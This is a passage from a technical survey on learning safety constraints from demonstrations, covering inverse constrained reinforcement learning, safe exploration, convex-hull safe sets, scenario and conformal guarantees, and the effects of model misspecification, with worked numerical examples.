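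The learner tries to find the feasible cost set, which contains every cost function that explains the expert's policy without penalising more actions than necessary. Let $A(s,a)$ be the reward advantage of an action, meaning how much more reward the agent would earn by taking $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert than by following the expert throughout. A cost function belongs to the set if it meets three conditions:

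- An action the expert takes leads to the same expected future cost as the expert's policy.
- An action the expert avoids, although it would earn more reward, leads to a higher expected cost.
- An action the expert avoids that would not earn more reward leads to no higher cost.

For a hard constraint, the third condition means that such actions are allowed, as they would be under a minimal constraint. A version space would leave open whether they are allowed or forbidden.

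Yue and colleagues show that the conditions are equivalent to

$$k(s,a) = A(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) + V^k(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^k(s')\big],$$

where $k$ is the cost, $\zeta$ scales the penalty for earning more than the expert, $V^k$ is the expected future cost under the expert's policy and $s'$ is the next state. With a hard constraint $V^k$ is zero, so only the first term remains.

If the learner has estimates $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities $P$ and $\hat A$ of the advantages, then for every cost in the true set there is one in the estimated set with an error of at most

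$$|k - \hat k| \;\le\; \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)\,V^k\big| + \big|A-\hat A\big|\,\zeta .$$

The error in $A$ comes from the learner's mistakes about where actions lead and what the expert does. Both shrink as the learner collects samples. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the bound on the cost error there is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the bound takes about four times as many visits.

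The first of two exploration algorithms, BEAR, treats this bound as a reward. It trains a policy to go where the bound is still large, collects samples, updates the bound and repeats. BEAR can waste effort on places that no sensible policy would visit. The second algorithm, PCSE, considers only exploration policies that might still be optimal, meaning those with a low estimated cost and a high estimated reward.

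The target is an accuracy $\eta$ in expected total cost, reached with probability at least $1-\delta$. It applies in both directions: each true feasible cost must have a close estimate, and each estimate must be close to a true one. With $S$ states and $A_n$ actions, the number of samples needed is at most on the order of

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\check\sigma^2\, S A_n}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\eta_K^2}\,,\;\; \frac{\sigma^2\,(6\eta_{K-1}+\epsilon)^2\, S A_n}{\Delta^2\,\eta_K^2} \right\},$$

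leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the bound for BEAR, and PCSE needs no more than the smaller of the two. Here $\eta_K$ and $\eta_{K-1}$ are the accuracies in the last round and the one before, $\epsilon$ is the cost budget, and $\Delta$ is the smallest cost advantage of any action. The constant $\check\sigma$ is the larger of $\sigma$ and $\sqrt 2$ times the highest possible cost of a step.

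The constant $\sigma$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the first term grows with the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead, multiplies the bound by about a million. The constant also becomes large if some action is almost as good as the expert's. These are worst-case limits and real problems may need far fewer samples, but nobody could use the formula to estimate how many a realistic task would need.

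Yue and colleagues compared the two algorithms with four standard exploration strategies, including random exploration. They used four grid worlds in which a random action replaced the agent's choice 5% of the time. PCSE needed the fewest samples, although all six strategies reached similar performance in the end. In two of the grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one because some forbidden cells had no effect on what the expert did. PCSE also worked in a maze with continuous positions.

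All this sampling presumes a simulator, or violations that do little harm, because the learner finds out where an action leads by taking it, even if the action is forbidden. PCSE limits the estimated cost of its exploration, but it starts with a margin of $4/(1-\gamma)$. If no step can cost more than 1, a policy's total cost can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so at first the limit excludes no policy. A robot in a real building could fall down the lift shaft long before its estimates became accurate.

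### Expanding outwards from known-safe states

Some methods avoid forbidden states while they explore, or at least make violations unlikely. They need a starting point known to be safe and a safety measurement that changes gradually. Suppose a robot must stay on ground with a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 1 per metre. If the robot is sure that the ground beneath it has a firmness of at least 5, all the ground within 3 metres is firm enough. It can walk towards the edge of that area, measure again and extend the area.

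SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, works this way. It looks for the best option, such as a setting for a medical device, and avoids any option whose value $f$ is below a threshold $h$. A Gaussian process gives each option $x$ a lower confidence bound $\ell_t(x)$. Another option $x'$ at a distance $d(x,x')$ counts as safe if

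$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $L$ is the fastest that $f$ can change with distance. Among the safe options, SafeOpt tries the one it is most uncertain about, provided that it might be the best or might extend the safe set.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and comes close to the best one it can safely reach. It may miss a better option that it can't safely reach. If a strip of soft ground separates two firm areas, the robot can't establish by exploring one side that the other is safe, but a person could tell it so if asked.

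A robot that explores also has to be able to get back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended the method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* so that an agent enters a state only if it can safely reach it and return from it. They tested this extension, SafeMDP, on a map of Mars with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A version that didn't check for a way back got stuck, and one that didn't check slopes attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge. SafeMDP avoided both failures and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

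But the rover didn't use the settings that the safety proof requires. In the proof, the confidence interval extends $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ observations can reveal about it. If both equal 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval at the tenth measurement extends 211 standard deviations each way. Turchetta and colleagues used 1.4 standard deviations to show that less conservative settings could work in practice. They also tuned other settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

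This is common. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the proven confidence intervals with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They propose a version with tighter intervals that are still valid, but it also needs the limit $B$, and it is hard to see how anyone would know $B$ for an unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type can't currently be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on such a limit.

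Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. Fiedler and colleagues' other algorithm, LoSBO, relies only on $L$, the maximum rate of change, for safety, and an engineer may be able to estimate $L$ from knowledge of the system. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the limit from data. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a limit that covers nearly all of them. Too low a limit can lead to unsafe trials, while too high a limit can stop the exploration early. Their method worked in simulations and on a real pendulum that a controller had to keep upright. But its guarantee assumes that the true function is about as irregular as the random ones, which the user again has to take on trust.

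*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead lets the user set the acceptable risk of a violation. In the paper, a learner started with records from a safe region of a dataset and chose more records to improve its predictions. The researchers had marked some records as off limits, mostly the unusual ones that would be most informative. The method kept the violation risk at the chosen level while the learner's predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than those of a learner with no restrictions, so caution doesn't always slow learning down. However, choosing records from a dataset can't hurt anyone, so using the method on a robot would be a harder test.

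These methods would help with cell c only if the danger became apparent gradually. A robot might detect a slope before it became too steep, but the floor in front of an open lift shaft can be level. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that without prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee safe exploration if safety changes abruptly. The robot would have to ask about the cell or use a sensor that could detect the shaft from a distance.

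## How much data a safety guarantee needs and what it covers

A learner can get more data by asking and exploring. How much it needs before a user can rely on the agent depends on what the user wants guaranteed: that the learner has recovered the true constraint, that the agent's policy is safe, or that this policy earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one.

A guarantee about safety, reward or recovering the constraint can hold without the others. While route B is open, an agent that takes it is safe and earns as much as any safe agent could, even if it doesn't know whether c is forbidden. After B closes, an agent that stays where it is remains safe, but if c is allowed, it earns less than it could. If the floor is slippery, an agent that has recovered the constraint perfectly may still be unsafe.

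Guaranteeing that a method will recover the constraints is especially hard, and Zhang and colleagues note that ICRL methods have few theoretical guarantees of this kind. Yue and colleagues' exploration algorithms do guarantee recovery, but the learner has to sample the environment widely and see the expert's choice in every state it visits. Papadopoulos and Vouros train a policy directly instead of recovering the constraints, so they don't have to choose among constraints that fit equally well. Guaranteeing that a policy is safe takes less information, and safe demonstrations can be enough.

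### Building a safe set from averages

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning (CoCoRL). The demonstrators obey the same constraints but may have different goals, which the learner doesn't need to know.

CoCoRL describes each state and action by $d$ features between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is speeding. It summarises a whole policy by its expected discounted total of each feature:

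$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each cost is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights $\phi_j$, so the total cost of a policy is $J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, which must not exceed an unknown limit $\xi_j$. With finitely many states and actions, any cost can be written as a weighted sum, because every state-action pair can have its own feature.

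The safe set $\mathcal{S}$ is the convex hull of the $k$ demonstrators' feature totals, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A policy belongs to it if $\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$ for some weights $\lambda_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1. Every such policy is safe, because

$$J_j(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_j(\pi_i)\;\le\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j .$$

Suppose one safe driver speeds 20% of the time and never follows too closely, while another follows too closely 20% of the time and never speeds. A policy that does each 10% of the time must be safe, whatever the weights and limits are. It doesn't have to drive like either of them, since only the averages matter. But a policy that never does either is outside the hull, and it isn't guaranteed to be safe because CoCoRL doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer.

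No set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because the hull's faces could themselves be the true constraints. The demonstrations cannot rule this out, since every demonstrator would be safe under those constraints, but any policy outside the hull would violate at least one. The hull is therefore the counterpart, for policies, of the guaranteed-safe set in a version space. It is also practical to use, because a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can treat its faces as constraints while optimising a new reward.

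If the demonstrators are also optimal, CoCoRL can identify some policies as unsafe. Suppose speeding is the only feature, and one driver speeds 10% of the time and another 20%. Unless the second driver is indifferent to speeding, they must like it, since they could have driven like the first. An optimal driver who likes speeding does it as much as the constraints allow, so the constraints must forbid speeding more than 20% of the time.

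The safety guarantee doesn't depend on any distribution of tasks, because its proof doesn't use the reward. The proof doesn't use how actions lead to new states either, so the guarantee still holds if the environment changes, as long as the costs stay the same and the agent can work out its new averages. The guarantee can fail if even one demonstrator is unsafe, because that can stretch the hull beyond the true limits. It can also fail if a feature is missing, such as the distance to pedestrians.

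The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so rare long visits to a hazard zone can count the same as frequent short ones. On the map, the demonstrators spend no time in c. If each cell has its own feature, no policy in the hull can spend time there either, so CoCoRL would keep the agent out of c, just like a learner that forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do.

### Why low regret needs better demonstrators

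The proof of safety requires the demonstrators to be safe, but not to be good at driving. If they all drive alike, though, the hull is tiny and may exclude every good policy for a new task. Lindner and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the expected reward of the best truly safe policy minus that of the best policy inside the hull.

If rewards are also weighted sums of the features, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal. Unless several corners tie for best, an optimal demonstrator therefore reveals a corner. CoCoRL has no regret on a new task if an earlier demonstrator revealed the best corner for that task.

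Suppose the true safe set has $N_v$ corners and tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, in which corner $v$ is best with probability $P(v)$. After $k$ demonstrations, the probability of any regret is at most

$$\sum_v P(v)\,\big(1-P(v)\big)^k,$$

because the new task has to need a corner that no earlier task needed. To keep this sum below $\delta$, it is enough to keep each term below $\delta/N_v$. Corners with $P(v)\le\delta/N_v$ meet this condition automatically. For the rest, the condition holds once

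$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(\delta/N_v)}{\ln(1-\delta/N_v)} .$$

With 8 corners and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 810 demonstrations. The bound is loose because a corner that tasks often need is very unlikely to be missing after that many. Bounding each term by its maximum, which occurs at $P(v)=1/(k+1)$, reduces the number to 59. If all eight corners are equally likely, 23 demonstrations are enough.

The 5% accounts for randomness in both the demonstrations and the next task, so it doesn't mean that the learner has a 95% chance of having recovered the whole safe set. A corner that one task in a thousand needs would still have a 94% chance of being missing after 59 demonstrations. If the agent faces a new kind of task, this guarantee no longer holds but the safety guarantee does, so the agent would remain safe but might do the task badly. The number of corners can also grow quickly, typically in proportion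 to $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ features.

Lindner and colleagues have a similar theorem for noisy demonstrators with rationality $\beta$:

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(\delta/N_v)}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\big)} .$$

With 8 corners, 10 features, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem requires about $10^{44}$ demonstrations. This number rises with $\beta$, even though more rational demonstrators should come closer to the corners. The proof also gives demonstrators a positive probability of landing on every corner. If policies vary continuously, a noisy demonstrator almost never lands exactly on a corner, so regret can approach zero without reaching it. The theorem is best read as showing that regret eventually shrinks, not as a guide to how much data to collect.

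### How many recordings each demonstrator needs

These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's exact averages. In practice it estimates them from recordings, and errors can push the hull past the true limits. Lindner and colleagues show that no cost exceeds its limit by more than $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each demonstrator provides more than

$$\frac{d\,\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

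trajectories. With 10 features, 3 constraints, 20 demonstrators, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 35,450 trajectories per demonstrator, or 709,000 in total.

The published proof leaves out a square in one step. Since each cost lies between 0 and 1, the corrected number of trajectories per demonstrator is $\ln(nk/\delta)/\big(2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\big)$. The error makes no difference here, because $d$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ both equal 10. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the corrected formula gives 3.5 million trajectories per demonstrator, while the published one gives 350,000.

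A tolerance of 0.1 is strict, since a policy's total cost could be as high as 10. With a tolerance of 1, 355 trajectories are enough, but they all have to come from the same policy, and few people would repeat the same behaviour that many times.

The paper also describes a more cautious hull that contains only the points that would be inside for every plausible value of the averages. This hull needs no tolerance, because every policy inside it is safe with high probability. But it takes much longer to compute when there are many features, and it can be empty if the estimates are poor. When each demonstrator provides only one recording, Lindner and colleagues say a guarantee needs an extra assumption, such as that the environment is deterministic or that every single trajectory is safe.

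### CoCoRL in practice

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount. CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Both results held when they moved the goals.

They compared it with three methods that infer rewards and carry over what they learn as an extra reward or penalty. None learned safe policies, even when given the demonstrators' true rewards. A small example shows why this can fail. Suppose an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to toss a fair coin. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal must be equal for both actions, but then choosing the same action every time is also optimal, and that breaks the limit. A shared penalty doesn't help if one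 expert likes both actions equally and another prefers the second, because no single penalty can balance the actions for both experts.

In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to go straight. It never returned an unsafe policy, though a policy counted as safe if collisions occurred in up to 5% of steps. With about 200 demonstrations, it earned high rewards. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, so the researchers used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. The policies from inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

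CoCoRL let the car go straight only because the researchers left most of the features out of the constraint. They kept just the four dangerous events that Yoo and Seo's driving test also used. Their full list also recorded which way the car had gone. Nobody in the demonstrations went straight, so with that feature included, the hull would have over-restricted the car by excluding going straight altogether.

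*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) extends the geometric idea to language models by learning the faces of a similar shape in a model's internal features. Because it learns the faces rather than drawing a hull around safe policies, Lindner and colleagues' proof doesn't automatically apply.

### Satisfying a sample of constraints

The scenario approach is useful when an agent can sample constraints but can't list them all. It draws $N$ constraints at random, finds the best plan that satisfies all $N$, and bounds the probability that this plan breaks a new constraint from the same distribution.

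A drone has to cross an obstacle whose top is somewhere between 1 and 3 metres high. The learner draws 59 heights from its posterior, and the drone flies just above the highest. If the posterior is accurate, the true height is like a 60th draw, which has a 1/60 chance of being the highest, so the drone's average risk of hitting the obstacle is about 1.7%.

More complicated plans need more samples. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, set out the general result for a plan with $d$ adjustable numbers. If $V$ is the probability that the plan breaks a new constraint, then

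$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},\qquad \mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{d}{N+1}.$$

The number $d$ appears because at most $d$ of the sampled constraints hold the best plan in place, and removing any of the others would leave the plan unchanged. A new constraint breaks the plan only if it would itself be one of those that matter among all $N+1$. The table shows how many samples are enough to be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5%:

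| Adjustable numbers in the plan | Samples needed | Bound on the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 93 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 181 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 311 | 3.2% |

The 95% is the chance that the sample was representative. Even if it was, the plan may still violate up to 5% of constraints. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that this remaining risk can be undesirable in safety-critical applications.

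The result also requires a convex problem, meaning that any blend of two allowed plans is allowed. Avoiding an obstacle usually isn't convex, because a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right hits the obstacle. If the agent chooses from $M$ plans fixed in advance, a simpler argument works. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) uses the bound that a plan with a risk above $\varepsilon$ satisfies all $N$ samples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The chance that at least one such plan passes is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so 80 samples are enough for the three routes on the map. But if c is forbidden with probability 0.5, at least one sample will almost certainly forbid it, and route C will fail.

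Researchers call these bounds distribution-free because they hold for any distribution the samples come from, but they don't ensure that the distribution is correct. When a learner samples from its posterior, the guarantee applies only to the learner's beliefs, and a wrong prior can make the guarantee useless. For example, if the prior probability that c is forbidden is 0.001, route C will probably pass all 80 samples even if c is an open lift shaft.

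Sampling real cases avoids this problem. Suppose a company maps 80 randomly chosen buildings from a large chain and looks for a rule of conduct that would be safe in all of them. The guarantee then covers other buildings in the chain, but not a hospital or factory. The company doesn't need to know each building's constraints exactly. Overly strict constraints are good enough if a rule can satisfy them all, because *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) proves that a solution based on stricter constraints has no higher risk under the true ones.

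People may also respond to the agent, for example by closing corridors that robots have started to use. *Performative Scenario Optimization* deals with this by sampling from the distribution that the agent's current decision would produce.

*Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) applies the scenario approach to demonstrations themselves, to learn the objective of an expert who always makes the single best choice. With enough demonstrations, the learned objective leads to the expert's choice in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new situations from the same distribution, with high confidence. A similar guarantee for constraints could hold even if the learner can't tell {a} from {a, c}, because both lead to route B whenever it is open.

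### Calibrating a learned constraint

Conformal prediction also relies on ranking. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that its basic form is a scenario problem with one adjustable number, in which the user discards the most extreme samples. If the drone flies above all but the highest five of the 59 sampled heights, its average risk is 6/60, or 10%. The argument requires exchangeable cases, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely.

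*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* applies conformal prediction to states in which a person stopped the robot, called error states here. For each of $N$ error states, the method measures the distance to the nearest other error state. It then picks the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest of these distances and marks every state within that distance of an error state as suspect. On average, the suspect region contains at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the states where the same policy would next go wrong. With 25 error states, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

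In one test, a simulated quadcopter crashed in 52% of its flights because its planner didn't know about some obstacles. With a warning system that missed at most 20% of errors, no more than about 10% of flights should crash without warning, and none of 50 test flights did.

The guarantee no longer held when the researchers made the planner avoid the suspect region. With a 10% miss rate, an average of 5% of flights should crash without warning, but 32% of the new flights collided. The region covered the old policy's errors, and a policy that avoids the region can make errors only outside it, so the crashes now happened at the corners of the obstacles. Keeping the old policy until its plan entered the region, and then steering towards a recorded safe flight, reduced collisions to 14%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) similarly uses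 conformal prediction to decide when a robot that might spill a bottle should switch to a fallback controller.

New conditions can weaken the guarantee even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the distribution of error states shifts by 0.1 in total variation distance, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than 0.1. With 25 recorded errors and a target miss rate of 5%, the bound in the sparse-feedback paper then allows a miss rate of up to 23%. In a test where a quarter of the training flights had started in one half of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% no matter how often later flights started there, but it rose sharply when no training flights had started in that half.

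*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) shows how to keep a conformal guarantee when the policy changes. The method widens the safety margin by the size of the change multiplied by a bound on how strongly the surroundings react to it. This allows gradual updates but requires knowing that bound.

A related problem arises when an optimiser searches for the best plan that a learned constraint allows. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, learn constraints from measurements rather than demonstrations. Their method predicts an outcome $\hat h(x)$ for each decision $x$, together with an estimate $\hat u(x)$ of the error. It allows $x$ only if the whole interval

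$$\hat h(x)\pm \hat q\,\hat u(x)$$

lies within the permitted range, where separate calibration data determine $\hat q$. In their experiments, the solutions met the target rate of satisfying the true constraint.

The proof assumes that, among truly allowed decisions, passing this test doesn't affect how often the intervals are right. This is questionable for an optimiser. Suppose the intervals are wrong for 100 of 1,000 possible plans. If forbidden shortcuts are among those 100, they will look like the best plans, and the optimiser will pick one of them far more than 10% of the time. Ovalle and colleagues themselves explain that optimisers systematically exploit small errors in learned constraints.

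### Counting trials without a violation

A user can also test the agent directly, without considering how it learned. If a policy breaks a rule in a fraction $p$ of trials, the probability of seeing no violations in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=300$ this is 4.9%, so 300 trials without a violation support a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ trials without a violation give a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the violation rate. If one violation occurs, the same conclusion requires 473 trials. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a violation.

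By this measure, the quadcopter's 50 flights without a collision support a collision rate below 5.8%, lower than the 10% from the conformal guarantee. The eleven successful plans from the Gaussian-process planner support only a failure rate below 24%.

The calculation needs no prior or assumptions about the expert, but it applies only to the tested policy. If developers test ten policies that each break a rule in 1% of trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a violation. Reporting only that policy's result would be misleading. Someone also has to recognise violations, which is difficult if nobody has written the constraint down.

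Above all, the trials must come from the same distribution as later use. An agent could make 300 trips on the map while route B is open and never break a rule. If B then closes, those trips provide no evidence that the agent will stay out of c.

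## Checking whether the uncertainty estimate can be trusted

Three hundred trips along route B provide no evidence about cell c if the expert always takes the shortest permitted route. But a Bayesian learner that assumes a noisy expert with rationality $\beta = 1$ expects about 1.8% of trips to follow route C if c is open, so it counts every trip along B as slight evidence that c is forbidden. With a prior of 0.5, the probability after $n$ trips is approximately

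$$P(c \text{ forbidden} \mid n \text{ trips}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.982^{\,n}} .$$

This gives 0.86 after 100 trips and 0.996 after 300. A learner with the right model of the expert would stay at 0.5.

The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption, and the posterior shows no sign of the mistake. A planner that uses this posterior will reject route C at almost any risk level, even if c is an ordinary corridor.

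### Why more data doesn't correct the error

Suppose the expert's behaviour follows a distribution $p^*$ that none of the learner's hypotheses matches exactly. Each hypothesis $\theta$ predicts a distribution $p_\theta$. As the number of independent demonstrations $n$ grows, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(D\mid\theta)}{P(D\mid\theta')} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\theta'}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

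With more demonstrations, the posterior odds between two hypotheses grow exponentially in favour of the one with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's real behaviour. As Robert Berk described in 1966, the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis even when every hypothesis is wrong.

"Nearest" means best at predicting what the expert does, not necessarily closest to the true rule. The real expert on the map takes B every time. The forbidden set {a, c} predicts exactly that, so its divergence is zero. With $\beta = 1$, the set {a} predicts B only 98.2% of the time, so its divergence is 0.018. Over 300 trips, this small difference produces odds of about 230 to 1 in favor of {a, c}, even if the true set is {a}.

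Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that a wrong model can also lead Bayesian inference to favour needlessly complicated models that predict badly. Their example was a linear regression where the model assumed constant noise but the noise varied from point to point. Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, 300 trips along B count as 30, and the probability that c is forbidden falls from 0.996 to 0.63. The learner remains nearly certain about a, for which it has real evidence. But the remedy only delays the error, because 3,000 trips would bring the probability for c back to 0.996.

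### Rules the learner can't represent

False certainty can also make an agent break rules. Suppose cell b is forbidden only at night, so the expert takes route B through b by day and route C through c by night. If the learner's description of a state leaves out the time, the learner will infer that both cells are always allowed, and its agent will take route B at night. More demonstrations of the same kind will never correct this error.

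Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a test for such cases. Their robot learns what a person wants rather than what is forbidden, but the idea carries over. Instead of fixing the person's rationality $\beta$, the robot infers it together with the objective $\theta$:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(\text{demonstration}\mid\theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta).$$

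If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$, the person's behavior looks almost random under all of the robot's hypotheses. A more likely explanation than randomness is that the person cares about something the robot's model leaves out.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model has three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. To compute the likelihood, the robot compares each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories. After a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot assigned high probability to the right objective and a high $\beta$. After a real person demonstrated the same behaviour, it still favoured the right objective, but with a lower $\beta$. The third demonstration was also perfect, but it kept the cup away from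 the person's body, which none of the three features could express. The robot's belief was then spread almost evenly over all the objectives and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$.

The robot's next step depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on. At $\beta = 0$ the robot ignores the correction automatically, because the correction is equally likely under every hypothesis and so the posterior equals the prior. Ignoring it seems risky if the person was trying to enforce a safety rule.

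The test works on the map if day and night trips are equally common. Every forbidden set that still fits the trips has a best-fitting $\beta$ of 0, because the expert seems not to care that C is four steps longer. But if only one trip in a hundred is at night, the best fit under {a} is about 1.15, which looks like an ordinary expert who occasionally errs. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its set of hypotheses is very flexible. A learner could also check whether the apparent mistakes have something in common, since random errors wouldn't all occur at night.

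A high $\beta$ doesn't prove that the model is right, either. The expert who always takes B looks perfectly rational under {a, c}, so the test would not reveal that the certainty about c is false. The test detects only data that no hypothesis explains well, as when Chou and colleagues' arm needed a second obstacle in its model, so it misses a false hypothesis that explains the data perfectly.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert and the reward

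*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses which errors in a model of the expert a reward learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes the expert is always optimal tolerates none. One that uses the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more probable, tolerates many kinds, and one that uses the maximum causal entropy model falls in between. This favours assuming a noisy expert, but a wrong noise level can still do harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

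Both results concern rewards, and knowing the reward makes constraint learning easier, so they don't apply directly. But the three routes show that a constraint learner can have the same weakness.

One remedy is to treat the expert's rationality as uncertain too. Suppose the learner gives equal prior probability to a noisy expert with $\beta = 1$ and a perfect optimiser. However many trips along B it sees, the probability that c is forbidden then rises only to 2/3. Trips without mistakes eliminate just one of the four combinations, a noisy expert with c open, and c is forbidden in two of the remaining three.

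It would be better to measure the expert's error rate on tasks with known rules. If the expert could take a permitted route four steps longer on each of 300 trips but never does, the learner can practically rule out $\beta = 1$ before inferring anything about c.

A learner that is wrong about the expert's reward can become too sure that a cell is forbidden, or not sure enough. Suppose cell a is allowed, but the expert dislikes the noise there and would walk three extra steps to avoid it. The expert takes B, and a learner that counts only steps becomes 99% sure after two trips that a is forbidden. Now suppose a is forbidden, but the learner wrongly believes that the expert enjoys the view along B as much as saving three steps. The view seems to explain the choice of B, so one trip raises the learner's probability that a is forbidden to only 0.58, instead of 0.89.

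### When the environment works differently

The learner also needs to know where actions lead. Suppose an expert crossing a slippery floor stays two cells away from a hole. A learner that assumes the floor isn't slippery won't attribute this detour to the risk of sliding, so it may conclude that the cells around the hole are forbidden too.

For reward learning, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that none of the standard models of the expert is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that many such models leave too much ambiguity to guarantee that a learned reward will work in a new environment, even if the dynamics change by an arbitrarily small amount. Constraint-learning methods that rely on a model of the environment, such as Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual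 method, may have the same problem.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, show that a mismatch between training and deployment can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their method, AR-ICRL, represents the mismatch as an opponent and has two parts:

1. Train a policy in a game against an opponent whose interference stands in for errors in the assumed dynamics. The policy has to stay safe despite this interference.
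2. Adjust the constraint so that this robust policy behaves like the expert, then train the policy again.

An opponent near the hole might push the robot sideways, so a robust policy would stay well away from it even if only the hole was forbidden. The learner could then explain the expert's wide detour without forbidding the surrounding cells. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) earlier developed a robust method for learning rewards.

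According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Xu and Liu tested AR-ICRL in grid worlds with random outcomes and on three simulated robot tasks. The robot tasks used fully random, partially random and adversarial noise, and AR-ICRL outperformed the methods they compared it with. But Liu and colleagues note that it mainly covers mismatched dynamics. It doesn't account for a mismatched reward, or for how the change in reward affects which states the agent visits, so the opponent wouldn't help with the expert who dislikes noise.

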